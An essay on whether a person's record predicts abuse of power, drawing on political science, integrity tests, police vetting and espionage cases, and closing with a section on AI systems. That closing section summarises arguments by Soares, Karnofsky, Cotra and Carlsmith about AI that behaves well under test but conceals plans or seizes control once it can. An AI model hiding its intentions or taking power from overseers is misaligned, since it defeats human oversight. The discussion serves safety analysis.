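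### What the experts already knew

The V-Party data appeared in 2020, so an expert who rated Hugo Chávez's party as it was before the 1998 Venezuelan election probably knew what Chávez had done since, and may have found his early speeches more sinister than they had seemed at the time. The experts gave the party 0.95. V-Party's statistical model corrects for differences in how experts use the rating scale, but it can't remove a bias they all share. Country experts also supply the ratings behind the index of democracy, so the same impression of a government could affect both the forecast and the measured outcome.

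*Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens, 2023) suggests that Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary are so well known that experts may interpret events elsewhere in their light, and lower a country's score when little has changed. Laebens adds that politicians learn from the same three countries, so the experts may be noticing a real increase in danger.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings were not simply a product of hindsight. The ruling parties of Turkey and Hungary, and Law and Justice in Poland, all started in the pluralist range. Law and Justice scored only 0.23 before it first won in 2005, and 0.71 when it returned to power ten years later. If experts had simply based their ratings on what happened later, they would have given all three parties high scores from the start. Medzihorsky and Lindberg repeated the analysis with a different measure of democracy and mostly found effects in the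 same direction, but with much wider margins of error.

Suppose hindsight moderately biased the experts' ratings, and without it they would have placed 15 of the 56 hits below the cut-off. The rate of decline would then be 23 per cent after anti-pluralist victories and almost 9 per cent after pluralist ones. The risk would still be 2.7 times as high after anti-pluralist victories, so the warning signs would probably still predict decline despite a bias of this size. But they would have missed 55 per cent of declines instead of 39.

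### The personalities of presidents and strongmen

A party's score leaves out the person at the top. The political scientist Ignacio Arana Araya has studied Latin American presidents, many of whom faced strict limits on how long they could serve. He summarises part of this work on the JOP blog, which belongs to *The Journal of Politics*. Of 302 presidents who governed for at least six months between 1945 and 2012, 31 challenged their term limits. They made 40 attempts, of which 29 succeeded. (Mexico is not included.)

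About one president in ten is a low base rate, but many of the 302 never reached the end of a term with a chance to extend it. Arana Araya also counted 221 presidents in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East who did reach that point between 1975 and 2018, and 30 per cent of them tried to stay in office. The two samples cover different regions and years, but they suggest that many leaders with a clean record on term limits never had a chance to try to extend their time in office.

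To measure personality, he asked 361 experts to fill in questionnaires about 152 of the Latin American presidents. He expected *dominant* leaders, who like to impose their will, to hate losing office. He also expected inexperienced leaders to underestimate the obstacles and to feel less bound by the customs of other politicians. As he predicted, the estimated chance of an attempt rose from 0.2 per cent for the least dominant presidents to 16.3 per cent for the most dominant, and from 1.4 per cent for highly experienced presidents to 9 per cent for those with no political experience.

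The result for inexperience is smaller but more trustworthy, because experience is a matter of biographical record. The dominance ratings come from experts, and an expert who remembers that a president overrode the constitution to stay in power will naturally describe him as dominant.

Trying to expand a president's powers is different from trying to stay in office longer. In *The Quest for Uncontested Power* (2021), Arana Araya examined 25 presidents who had tried to increase their powers by changing the constitution, and found that risk-taking and assertive leaders were more likely to try. His 2026 book extends the research to 2021 and to more than 300 presidents. According to *Identifying Autocratizers with Ignacio Arana Araya* (Marcellus, 2026), the book reports the same division, attributing attempts to overstay to dominance and inexperience, and attempts to expand presidential powers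 to risk-taking and assertiveness. If this is right, no single "authoritarian personality" explains both.

In *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared the personalities of 14 leaders whom observers often call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Narendra Modi, with those of 143 other candidates in elections between 2016 and 2019. On a scale from 0 to 4, experts rated the 14 at an average of 3.05 for psychopathy, meaning callousness and impulsiveness, and the others at 2.15. They also rated the 14 as more narcissistic and manipulative, and less agreeable. Part of the gap reflects political leaning, since right-wing candidates outside the group scored 2.55 for psychopathy.

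We can learn little about prediction from this, and Nai and Toros say they are not offering a predictive model. They chose the 14 by reputation, and the experts knew those reputations when they filled in their questionnaires after the election. Several of the 14 had already governed for years. Some politicians with no such reputation also scored very high, such as Emmanuel Macron on narcissism.

### Facts that nobody can reinterpret

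A study can avoid hindsight by using only facts recorded before a leader took office. *Leader Characteristics and Constitutional Compliance*, a working paper by Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), does this for 943 leaders who governed between 1950 and 2010. It measures how well each country kept 14 common constitutional guarantees, such as free speech, independent courts and protection from torture. A country scored 1 for a guarantee it kept, 0 for one it broke and 0.5 for one that was not in its constitution. The figures below account for lasting differences between countries and between constitutions.

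| Background | Difference in compliance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Member of an extreme left-wing party | −0.68 |
| Took power irregularly | −0.28 |
| Military career | −0.14 |
| Past in a revolutionary movement or in opposition to a dictatorship | None detectable |
| Ten more years of political experience | +0.05 |
| Legal education | +0.10 |
| Country is a democracy | +0.89 |

Most of these effects are small. A military career makes about a sixth as much difference as whether the country is a democracy. The large figure for the extreme left mostly concerns communist leaders, many of whom ran one-party states, so it may reflect the party more than the individual. Gutmann and colleagues had no equivalent measure for the extreme right.

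Politicians who had broken the law to fight a dictatorship were, on average, no more likely than others to violate the constitution in office. This fits Kamtekar's point that actions that look alike to an observer can mean quite different things to the people acting.

In *Indispensable* (2012), Gautam Mukunda distinguishes *filtered* leaders, whom other politicians have vetted over a long career, from *unfiltered* ones, who rise quickly or from outside. He argues that party elites remove both unusually good and unusually bad candidates, so filtered leaders should be much alike, while unfiltered ones should include both the best and the worst. He found roughly this pattern when he compared the careers of American presidents with historians' rankings. His favourite example of an unfiltered success is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress.

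A difference in spread can matter a great deal even if the averages are equal. Suppose that conduct in both groups follows a bell curve with the same average, but the standard deviation is one and a half times as large among unfiltered leaders. Conduct three standard deviations worse than average for filtered leaders would then be only two standard deviations worse than average for unfiltered leaders. About 1 filtered leader in 740 would be at least that bad, compared with 1 unfiltered leader in 44. A study that compared only the averages would find no effect of experience.

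Filtering removes only what the people doing it can see and want to remove. Richard Nixon had been a congressman, a senator and, for eight years, vice president before he became president.

### Chávez, Orbán and Washington

Chávez is the clearest case of a politician whose earlier record predicted abuse of office. In February 1992, as a lieutenant colonel, he led a failed coup attempt against Venezuela's elected president and went to prison for two years. During the 1998 election campaign, he told a television interviewer that he was willing to hand over power after five years. He stayed in power until his death in 2013. Venezuela's score for electoral democracy fell from 0.72 in 1999 to 0.33 in 2015, when his successor was in office. The coup attempt was a better guide to how he would govern than the interview.

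But a coup attempt is high-stakes conduct. Chávez had already tried to seize power before voters gave it to him, so predicting how he would use it required little generalisation from one situation to another. Most politicians' records contain no comparable evidence, and neither does low-stakes conduct such as keeping a chess club's accounts.

Viktor Orbán's early career did not predict his conduct after 2010. In June 1989, at 26, he called for free elections and the withdrawal of Soviet troops before a huge crowd in Budapest. Fidesz, which he helped found, was then a liberal youth movement. Orbán had a law degree and had studied at Oxford, and both legal and Western education are associated with better compliance in Gutmann and colleagues' data. He also governed from 1998 to 2002 and left office after losing an election. He returned to power in 2010, and Hungary's democracy score fell from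 0.81 to 0.49 in eight years.

Any of the three explanations for a misleading record could apply to Orbán. He may have been an opportunist who called himself a liberal while liberalism was popular, or he may have sincerely changed his mind after losing in 2002. He may also have always wanted to win permanently and only got the chance in 2010, when his alliance won 53 per cent of the vote and two thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution. Someone who kept the record up to date would also have had his 2009 speech, in which he looked forward to fifteen or twenty years of politics dominated by one large party.

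At the end of the American War of Independence, George Washington commanded an army that Congress had failed to pay, and some of his officers were talking of defying the civilian government. He dissuaded them in March 1783, and that December he resigned his commission and went home. He later served two terms as president and left office in 1797, although no law required him to. His restraint in 1783 predicted his restraint in 1797 very well, and better than his military career did, which would count against him in the statistics above.

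Again, the evidence comes from his conduct when he already had power. Washington's contemporaries knew how he would treat an office because they had seen him give one up, which is the test in the Greek proverb. He was scrupulous about power that belonged to Congress, but he held on to his power over the people he enslaved, who had no means to resist him. During his presidency, he sent those he had brought to Pennsylvania out of the state at intervals, so that they could not claim freedom under a state law after six months' residence.

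### Weak parties, courts and publics

A situationist would say that politicians everywhere would like fewer constraints, and that what happens depends on who can stop them. Orbán's two periods in office are good evidence for this. He held the same post under much the same constitution, but had a two-thirds majority only the second time. He was also twelve years older by then, so the comparison doesn't rule out that he had changed.

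Laebens' research supports part of the situationist case. She identified 26 leaders between 1989 and 2019 who came to power democratically and then tried to weaken both the institutions that checked them and the voters' ability to remove them. Democracy broke down in only a minority of these cases, and most of the leaders were forced out. Álvaro Uribe in Colombia and Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic, for example, lost power before they could do much damage.

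So some of the 137 false alarms may have been leaders who tried and failed. A study that counts only declines groups them with leaders who behaved well. The attempt matters more than its success for judging character, but expert ratings of institutions tend to miss attempts that changed nothing.

Public opinion seems to matter too. In about 100 democracies between 1990 and 2019, anti-pluralist governments were associated with greater democratic decline where fewer citizens supported democracy. Where support is high, leaders may fear losing votes or facing strikes and mass protests. In Venezuela and Bolivia, however, support for democracy rose while democracy declined.

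*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) measures *personalism*, the extent to which one person dominates politics, using ten items. Eight are facts from before the leader took office, such as whether he had founded the party that backed him and whether he had ever held local office for it, so his later behaviour cannot affect them. Frantz and colleagues found that personalism was associated with a higher chance of democratic erosion, and they recommend treating a leader's founding of his own party as a warning sign.

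Frantz and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Senior figures in an old party have worked together for years and have careers that don't depend on the leader, so they can act together against him. In a party that exists to get one person elected, senior figures owe their careers to that person. The researchers also found that leaders who founded their parties became more dominant with each year in office, while leaders chosen by an existing party did not.

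Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan all fit this description. But Rafael Caldera, the president before Chávez, also founded a party for his own campaign, and he left office when his term ended. Berlusconi founded his party too.

Founding a party is a fact about a leader, but it also changes his situation. A leader who builds a party of loyalists has, before taking office, already removed some of the people who could have stopped him. This makes it hard to tell how much of his later conduct is due to character and how much to circumstances. Medzihorsky and Lindberg's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Their index ranked pairs of elections correctly 79 times in 100, and adding facts about each country's courts, economy and neighbours raised this only to 83. That could mean circumstances matter little, or that dangerous parties tend to win where circumstances are already bad.

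This research suggests that a politician's record gives some indication of whether he will try to abuse office, and that institutions strongly affect whether he succeeds. The record is most useful when it includes statements or acts concerning power itself. None of the research shows that a politician's honesty in small private matters predicts whether he will respect a court ruling.

### A forecast made in advance

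In *The Presidential Character* (1972), James David Barber came closer than most to making a real forecast. He classified presidents by how much energy they put into the job and whether they enjoyed it. He classed Nixon as *active-negative*, meaning that he worked hard but got little pleasure from it, and warned that such a president might cling to a failing course when he felt his power was threatened. The book came out before most Americans had heard of Watergate. Nixon spent two years trying to cover up his aides' part in a burglary and resigned in August 1974.

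The prediction was impressive, but it was only one, about one man, and was worded loosely enough to fit many kinds of failure. Barber's categories do less well on other presidents. Herbert Hoover was also active-negative, but he was stubborn without abusing his office. Franklin Roosevelt was active-positive, the type Barber considered healthiest, yet he tried to add friendly justices to the Supreme Court and interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

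A fair test would need many forecasts made public before the vote. Ahead of every national election in a democracy, a panel drawn from different political camps would score each party and leader with a chance of winning, state the probability that the winner would abuse the office, and store the figures in an archive that no one could alter. The panel would have to define abuse in advance, with examples such as ignoring a court ruling, trying to lift a term limit or refusing to accept defeat, and failed attempts would count. Other researchers, who had not seen the scores, would record what each winner did over the whole term and analyse first-time winners separately.

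Researchers should then compare the forecasts with simpler ones. A common measure is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. For the 771 elections, always forecasting 12 per cent, the overall rate of decline, would score 0.105. Forecasting 29 per cent for anti-pluralist winners and 6 per cent for the rest would score 0.095, about 9 per cent better. A third simple forecast should use only facts about the country, such as the strength of its courts. If adding the politicians' records to those facts did not improve the score, voters would learn little from the records beyond what they could already learn from the state of the country.

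Very close elections would help to separate the party's effect from the country's. Countries where an anti-pluralist party narrowly wins should be much like those where one narrowly loses, so any later difference between them would be due mainly to who governs. However, there are few such elections, and even the main test would be slow. At the average rate in Medzihorsky and Lindberg's data, ten years would yield roughly 160 elections, 40 anti-pluralist victories and 19 declines. That would be enough to confirm a difference as large as 29 per cent versus 6 per cent, but not to show which traits matter most.

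Researchers could use past elections to test, without the benefit of hindsight, whether what politicians say before taking office predicts abuse of office. They could collect speeches and interviews from before each vote, remove the names, dates and places, and ask people who don't know the country to rate them. Some speakers would be hard to disguise, such as a candidate who mentions his own coup attempt.

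## What a passed vetting is worth when the candidate can hide

Voters have only a politician's public record to go on, but an employer can also question candidates, call their former bosses, check criminal records and reject anyone who looks risky. People tend to treat candidates who pass as safe. How much a pass should reassure an employer depends on how many people who would abuse the post also pass, and those people have good reason to try.

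Suppose 1,000 people apply for posts like the town treasurer's, and 50 of them would abuse the post if they got it. A check catches 60 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 950. It flags 220 people, of whom 30 are would-be abusers. Of the 780 who pass, 20 would abuse the post, which is 2.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all applicants.

Now suppose the would-be abusers know what the check looks for. They pay off their debts, choose friendly referees and answer questions as an honest person would, so the check catches only 24 per cent of them.

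| | Would-be abusers don't conceal | Would-be abusers conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be abusers flagged | 30 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Other people flagged | 190 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| People who pass | 780 | 798 |
| Would-be abusers among those who pass | 20 (2.6%) | 38 (4.8%) |

When candidates can conceal their conduct, a pass lowers the risk that they will abuse the post only from 5 per cent to 4.8. The town could not detect the concealment from its own files, because about four fifths of the candidates pass with or without it. Concealment reduces the correlation between failing the check and abusing the post from 0.21 to 0.02. The first figure is close to the usual one for Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren.

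The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of would-be abusers for each person who is not one:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of abusers who pass / share of others who pass)

Without concealment, would-be abusers pass 40 per cent of the time and other candidates 80 per cent, so a pass halves the odds that a candidate is a would-be abuser. With concealment, would-be abusers pass 76 per cent of the time, so a pass lowers those odds by only 5 per cent. A pass is reassuring only if would-be abusers fail more often than other candidates, and it is a bad sign if they fail less often. That could happen when a form asks about past drug use or petty theft, because honest people may admit to things that a practised liar leaves out. If the check flagged only 10 per cent of would-be abusers, they would make up 5.6 per cent of those who passed, compared with 5 per cent of all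 candidates.

### Integrity tests

Many employers give applicants an *integrity test*, a questionnaire meant to predict honesty and reliability at work. Some versions include direct questions about past theft, while others look like ordinary personality questionnaires.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. It estimated that integrity test scores correlated at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, but those ratings mostly reflect whether someone does good work. The tests also predicted theft, absence and disciplinary problems. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report on the same research, found that they predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone.

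*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) separated the evidence on misconduct by source. After statistical corrections, test scores correlated at 0.42 with employees' reports of their own misconduct, but at only 0.15 with employers' records of it and 0.11 with other people's reports.

We can apply these figures to the 1,000 candidates if we assume that test scores and misconduct both follow bell curves, and that the 50 would-be abusers are the worst 5 per cent for misconduct. If the town flagged 220 people at random, it would catch 11 of the 50. If it flagged the 220 with the worst scores, it would catch about 27 at a correlation of 0.42 and about 16 at 0.15. With the lower correlation, would-be abusers would still make up 4.4 per cent of the people who passed.

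Concealment could explain part of the gap. Someone who admits or hides petty theft on the test will probably do the same in a later survey, so the correlation of 0.42 may partly reflect candour. Employers' records contain only the misconduct that somebody noticed, so even an excellent test would correlate weakly with them. The true figure could well lie between the two correlations, but nobody can correct for undiscovered thefts.

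Researchers disagree about how much of the fall since 1993 is real. Van Iddekinge and colleagues used stricter rules for including studies, partly because critics distrusted the field's reliance on unpublished data from companies that sell the tests. They report in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that this analysis covered only part of the evidence.

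With any hiring method, a company that rejects low scorers never learns how they would have behaved, and the people it hires have similar scores, which lowers the measured correlation between scores and later performance. Researchers call this *range restriction* and adjust their estimates upwards to allow for it. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that earlier researchers had adjusted too far. They concluded that selection methods are still useful, but that their correlations with later performance are "considerably lower than previously thought".

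None of this shows how far a determined applicant can fake a good score. The US Defense Department asked its Personnel and Security Research Center, PERSEREC, whether it should give psychological tests to all its applicants. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) advised against it for now, partly because applicants would probably misrepresent themselves with so much at stake. It recommended testing only people in the riskiest jobs, with questionnaires that include scales for detecting false answers.

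### What a police applicant's file shows

A candidate can lie on a questionnaire more easily than he or she can erase a dismissal or an arrest. In *Bad Cops*, Fyfe and Kane (2005) compared all 1,543 officers whom the New York police dismissed for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with randomly chosen classmates from the police academy. Officers with arrests, traffic violations or failures in other jobs before they joined were more likely to be dismissed.

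A more recent study followed 6,075 officers at more than 150 American agencies for up to five years. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study: Police Misconduct Often Traceable to Warning Signs before Hire*, officers with a record of professional misconduct were more than six times as likely to be fired from their new jobs as those without one. The ratio among financial advisers was similar. Bad credit, frequent job changes, domestic violence and a bad temper were also warning signs.

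In this study, recruits who had already worked in law enforcement were a greater liability, including for excessive force. This is surprising, because previous police work involves the same powers and temptations and so might seem the best evidence of how a recruit will behave. Perhaps some of them had changed forces to escape trouble. The town should therefore find out why an experienced deputy left her last job before it counts the experience in her favour.

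*The value of criminal history and police intelligence in vetting and selection* gives some idea of how many people such checks miss by comparing 99 British officers who committed serious misconduct with 99 who did not. Vetting had raised an average of 1.19 concerns per officer in the misconduct group and 0.86 in the other group. This small difference probably understates what vetting achieves, because the comparison leaves out applicants whom vetting rejected.

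Police intelligence reports distinguished the officers better, with an average of 0.56 for each officer in the misconduct group and 0.09 for each of the others. Such reports come from other people, so an applicant cannot simply leave them off a form. But 0.56 each is only about 55 reports among 99 officers, so at least 44 of them had none. (Here, too, the evidence on experience points the other way, since 18 per cent of the comparison group had transferred from another police agency and nobody in the misconduct group had.)

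### Spies who had clearances

American spies offer a harder test, because most of them held security clearances and some had strong reasons to lie. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), a PERSEREC study, reports that at least six of 150 known spies obtained or kept a clearance while they were already spying. James Clark had been spying for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986, and he got it by lying about his long involvement in Communist groups. James Hall, an army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviet and East German intelligence services, even though he lived lavishly and told conflicting stories about where the money came from.

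About 80 per cent of the spies had shown at least one behaviour that the clearance rules treat as a concern, such as heavy drinking or unexplained money. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that such problems are too common among people with clearances, and spies too rare, for the problems to predict espionage. In the 1990s, about two Americans a year are known to have started spying, and in 2000 about 2.1 million people held Defense Department clearances. A check that flagged 80 per cent of the new spies and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag about 105,000 people to find one or two spies.

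The spies also help to separate concealment from change, because researchers can ask whether someone already meant to betray secrets when he took the job. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of crimes that involved taking Defense Department material without permission. Nine had sought out a particular job or career in order to take material, and there was no evidence of this for the other 74. So even a flawless test of applicants' intentions might have stopped only about one in nine.

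Fischer's *Espionage* describes a government project in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed about thirty convicted spies, most of them in prison. None had entered a position of trust intending to spy.

These figures probably understate concealment. Jaros and colleagues relied on public sources, which may not record what someone intended years earlier, and a prisoner may prefer to describe himself as a decent man who went wrong. The best concealers are also the least likely to be caught, and so to appear in the data. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, a quarter of the spies were stopped before they passed any information, but only one of those recruited by a foreign intelligence service was.

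The case of Ana Montes shows how long someone trained in concealment can keep spying. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015*, recounts that a fellow graduate student recruited her to spy for Cuba in the mid-1980s. The two travelled there secretly in 1985 for training that included practice lie-detector tests. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years.

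Still, unless the public record is badly wrong, most of the 83 did not start out with a plan. That does not prove that they changed. Some may have been willing to sell secrets all along but had none to sell. Money was the most common motive in the cases Jaros and colleagues studied, but few of the offenders seem to have been in financial trouble. This suggests greed, which may long predate a job.

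Others look more like cases of change. Jeffrey Carney, an air force sergeant in Berlin in the early 1980s, was gay at a time when he could not safely say so, and he became desperately unhappy. He told his supervisors, "You need to take my clearance." He was hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and let him keep his access. He began to spend time with East German agents, who were kind to him, and for the next six years he gave them highly classified material.

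Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 of the 150 spies had gone through a divorce, a bereavement, a new love affair or a similar upheaval in the months before they tried to spy. They warn that most people have ups and downs in any eight-month period, so the figure does not show that upheavals cause espionage. An interview about an applicant's plans would miss both a later change in the person and a disposition that nothing had yet triggered, so the distinction matters less to an employer than it might seem.

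### Controls that work after the appointment

Herbig and Wiskoff argue that the government should shift effort from new applicants to people who already have access. A later check can help even if it misses what is wrong. David Boone, an army codebreaker, offered his services to the Soviet embassy in 1988. Two years later investigators noticed his debts and withdrew his access to secrets, although nobody suspected him of spying until 1998.

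Colleagues are another source of warnings. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros et al. studied, somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. A quarter of the offenders had talked to someone uninvolved about what they were doing.

Institutions also limit what an official can do, regardless of what anyone thinks of her. The town can require two signatures on every large payment. Suppose it hires from the 798 people who passed the check when would-be abusers hid their intentions. The check lowers the chance of a bad treasurer only from 1 in 20 to 1 in 21, but if the town chooses two officials independently from this pool, the chance that both are would-be abusers is about 1 in 440.

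In practice, the two are rarely independent. A treasurer may help choose her deputy, or the deputy may sign whatever the treasurer puts in front of her, as we might expect from Milgram's participants. Dishonest people also find one another. Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant in Germany, ran a spy ring in which one of his recruits recruited two more soldiers.

Audits can catch both an official who hid her dishonesty during vetting and one who became dishonest later, because they examine what she has done rather than her character. If each annual audit had an even chance of exposing a dishonest treasurer, only one in eight such treasurers would remain undetected after three years. Detection helps only if the council can then dismiss the treasurer.

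A probation period makes dismissal easier and limits the damage in the meantime. It should expose people who are careless, impatient or unable to resist small sums, but it is much less likely to expose someone who knows when it ends and behaves well until then.

### Hume's knaves and Frey's reply

David Hume gave the classic argument for such controls in his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741). He endorsed a maxim of political writers that, when designing a constitution's checks, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only for his private interest. He thought it strange that this maxim could be true in politics though false in fact, and his explanation applies directly to the chess club. People are generally more honest in private life than in public life, he wrote, because concern for their reputation restrains them. Someone who acts for a party loses much of this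 restraint, since his own side will approve of whatever serves it.

The economist Bruno Frey replied in a 1997 paper, "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues". Many people do their duty because they think it right. If the rules treat them as likely cheats, Frey argued, they may stop seeing honesty as their own responsibility and do only what the rules can enforce. Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect with money when they surveyed Swiss residents about a proposed nuclear waste site nearby. About half were willing to accept it, but only about a quarter were when offered compensation.

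The survey is indirect evidence about distrust, because a payment is not an audit. But suppose that, among the 1,000 candidates, an audit exposes half of those who abuse the post and offends some honest people so much that they start to abuse it too. The audit would have to turn another 50 people dishonest before as much abuse went undetected as with no audit. If it exposed only one abuser in ten, six more would be enough. Frey's objection is therefore strongest against controls that offend honest people but catch few abusers.

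The town can also reduce the insult by auditing every treasurer the same way, so that an audit doesn't imply suspicion. An honest treasurer may even welcome the audit, because it gives her a way to answer rumours.

### When the last step cannot be reversed

Many institutions hand over power gradually. A town might let a new treasurer approve payments of up to $1,000 in her first year, $50,000 in her third and the whole budget in her sixth. Each step brings a larger temptation while the council can still dismiss her. This is a sensible way to bring out a disposition that smaller temptations have not triggered.

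It works badly against someone patient. Let g be what a dishonest treasurer could steal now, G what she could steal after the last promotion, and p her chance of getting that far if she behaves. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, she does better to wait if

p × G > g

If she could steal $50,000 today but has an 80 per cent chance of eventually controlling $5 million with nobody checking, waiting is worth $4 million to her on average. She will therefore pass every step, just as an honest treasurer would, so by the rule for odds the council learns nothing from her passes.

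Giving a candidate power in steps fails most completely if the last step gives her control over the people who could remove her, such as the power to appoint the auditor and command the police. She behaved well in the earlier steps while others could still punish her, so more steps of that kind would not test how she behaves once they can't. Orbán's departure from office in 2002 was therefore weak evidence of what he would do with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution. Washington's resignation of his command was much better evidence, because he commanded an army at the time.

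The town does not have to give anyone unchecked control of its money. It can let the treasurer manage the whole budget while the council chooses the auditor and a court outside the town hears any case against her. These checks protect the town if she changes in office. They also mean a thief gains less by waiting, because she never gets to handle the town's millions unchecked.

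## The argument from human character to AI systems

The town's safeguards would be useless against a dictator, who can dismiss the auditor, the council and the court. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares uses the example of a would-be dictator to explain why AI systems' good behaviour in tests does not reassure him. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

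Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator. It could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses the position. Soares thinks this test would be unreliable. The townspeople are watching Bob, and they can still beat him up or refuse him the job. Once he commands the army, he can use it to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. He never had that option in the town, so his conduct there doesn't show whether he would take it.

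Soares worries about AI systems that could do scientific research on their own and use the results to overpower everyone else. Developers could try to trick such a system into believing that it had a chance to take over, but they would need a theory of how it thinks to know that its state in the laboratory matched its state when the chance was real. That theory would get its first proper test only when the system had a real chance. Soares compares this with Newton's mechanics, which predicted almost everything very accurately but fails at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

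### King Lear and Lance Armstrong

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses the name *King Lear problem* for the difficulty that how people treat you while you have power over them is poor evidence of how they will treat you once they have power over you. Shakespeare's Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt once he is off the throne. Karnofsky describes the problem as a form of *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it later encounters. This shift is especially inconvenient because it happens just when the system becomes able to defeat humanity.

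Karnofsky distinguishes this from the *Lance Armstrong problem*, which is concealment. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until investigators found that he had led a sophisticated doping programme. If developers change how they train an AI system and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky thinks the last could be useful if developers audited the system often, but it would not protect them once they had lost the power to act on an audit.

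Karnofsky's examples blur the distinction between concealment and sincere good behavior that later changes. Lear's daughters lied when they professed their love, and Volkswagen, which he also cites, hid its cars' emissions by programming the engines to limit them only during laboratory tests. A purer case of the King Lear problem is a system that sincerely behaves well while people are in control and behaves differently when they are not, either because power changes it or because the new situation triggers a disposition it already had.

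Whether an AI system is concealing a plan or has an untriggered disposition affects what might help. Karnofsky suggests that if developers could be sure an AI system never deceived them, they could ask it whether a given system would disempower humans. Asking would expose a concealed plan, but it might miss an untriggered disposition, because a system that has never had the chance to disempower humans could be honestly wrong about what it would do.

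Karnofsky also quotes an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and take a parent's place, using only interviews or a work trial, with no CVs or references. Some applicants are "saints", who really want to help. Others are "sycophants", who want to please the child now even if it does harm later, or "schemers", who want the wealth and power for themselves. The child may not be able to tell good management from bad, whereas the townspeople in Bob's story would probably recognise an abuse of power.

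### The argument in premises

Without the stories, the argument runs as follows.

1. In ordinary tests, an AI system never has a real chance to seize control, because a test that offered one could itself end in disaster.
2. Systems with quite different goals behave alike as long as they have no such chance.
3. Some of those goals would lead a system to seize control if it could.
4. So good conduct in ordinary tests does not tell those goals apart, and does not show what the system would do with a real chance.

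The second premise is plausible because a system can have many reasons to behave well. It may want to help, or it may want the approval that good behaviour earns. Or it may want power, and behave well because it expects developers to modify it or shut it down if it misbehaves. Glaucon made much the same point about the just man whom everybody honours for his justice.

The argument compares only systems that pass the tests, so its conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Tests still eliminate dangerous systems whose behavior reveals the danger. As with the town's candidates, how strongly a pass indicates safety depends on how many dangerous systems also pass.

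So developers can learn something from tests, but not how many of the systems that pass are dangerous. For that, Soares relies on a separate claim about training. He expects AI systems to end up pursuing odd by-products of whatever developers reward, much as natural selection favoured reproduction and left humans with a taste for ice cream. Bob's story doesn't support this claim, so someone could accept everything Soares says about Bob and still think that most well-behaved AI systems are harmless.

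### Strange motives and safe conduct

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the argument. Developers can safely train and test a system only in situations where it can't cause a catastrophe, but they need it to behave well in situations where it can. If it fails there, they may not get another try. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

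He doesn't think it is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend, also called Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. (This confidence presumably draws on what he knows about people in general as well as on Bob's record.)

Carlsmith also describes a case in which an AI system's good behavior seems likely to carry over to a new situation. Suppose that pressing a button would give the system more computing power and so help it with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button, but they can't test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training and then check that the system still doesn't press the button when it meets them. If it passes, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans. But Carlsmith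 says that a real chance at power may differ from every safe situation in ways that one group of fans doesn't differ from another.

In a later essay in the same series, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that AI systems will have alien motives and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith finds alien motives plausible, but says they imply only that systems will behave oddly in some situations, not that they will behave catastrophically in the situations they actually meet. Image-recognition software makes mistakes that no human would, yet it classifies most new photographs well enough. Similarly, an AI system might value "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some other cases. Those cases need not include ones where lying would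 help the system gain power.

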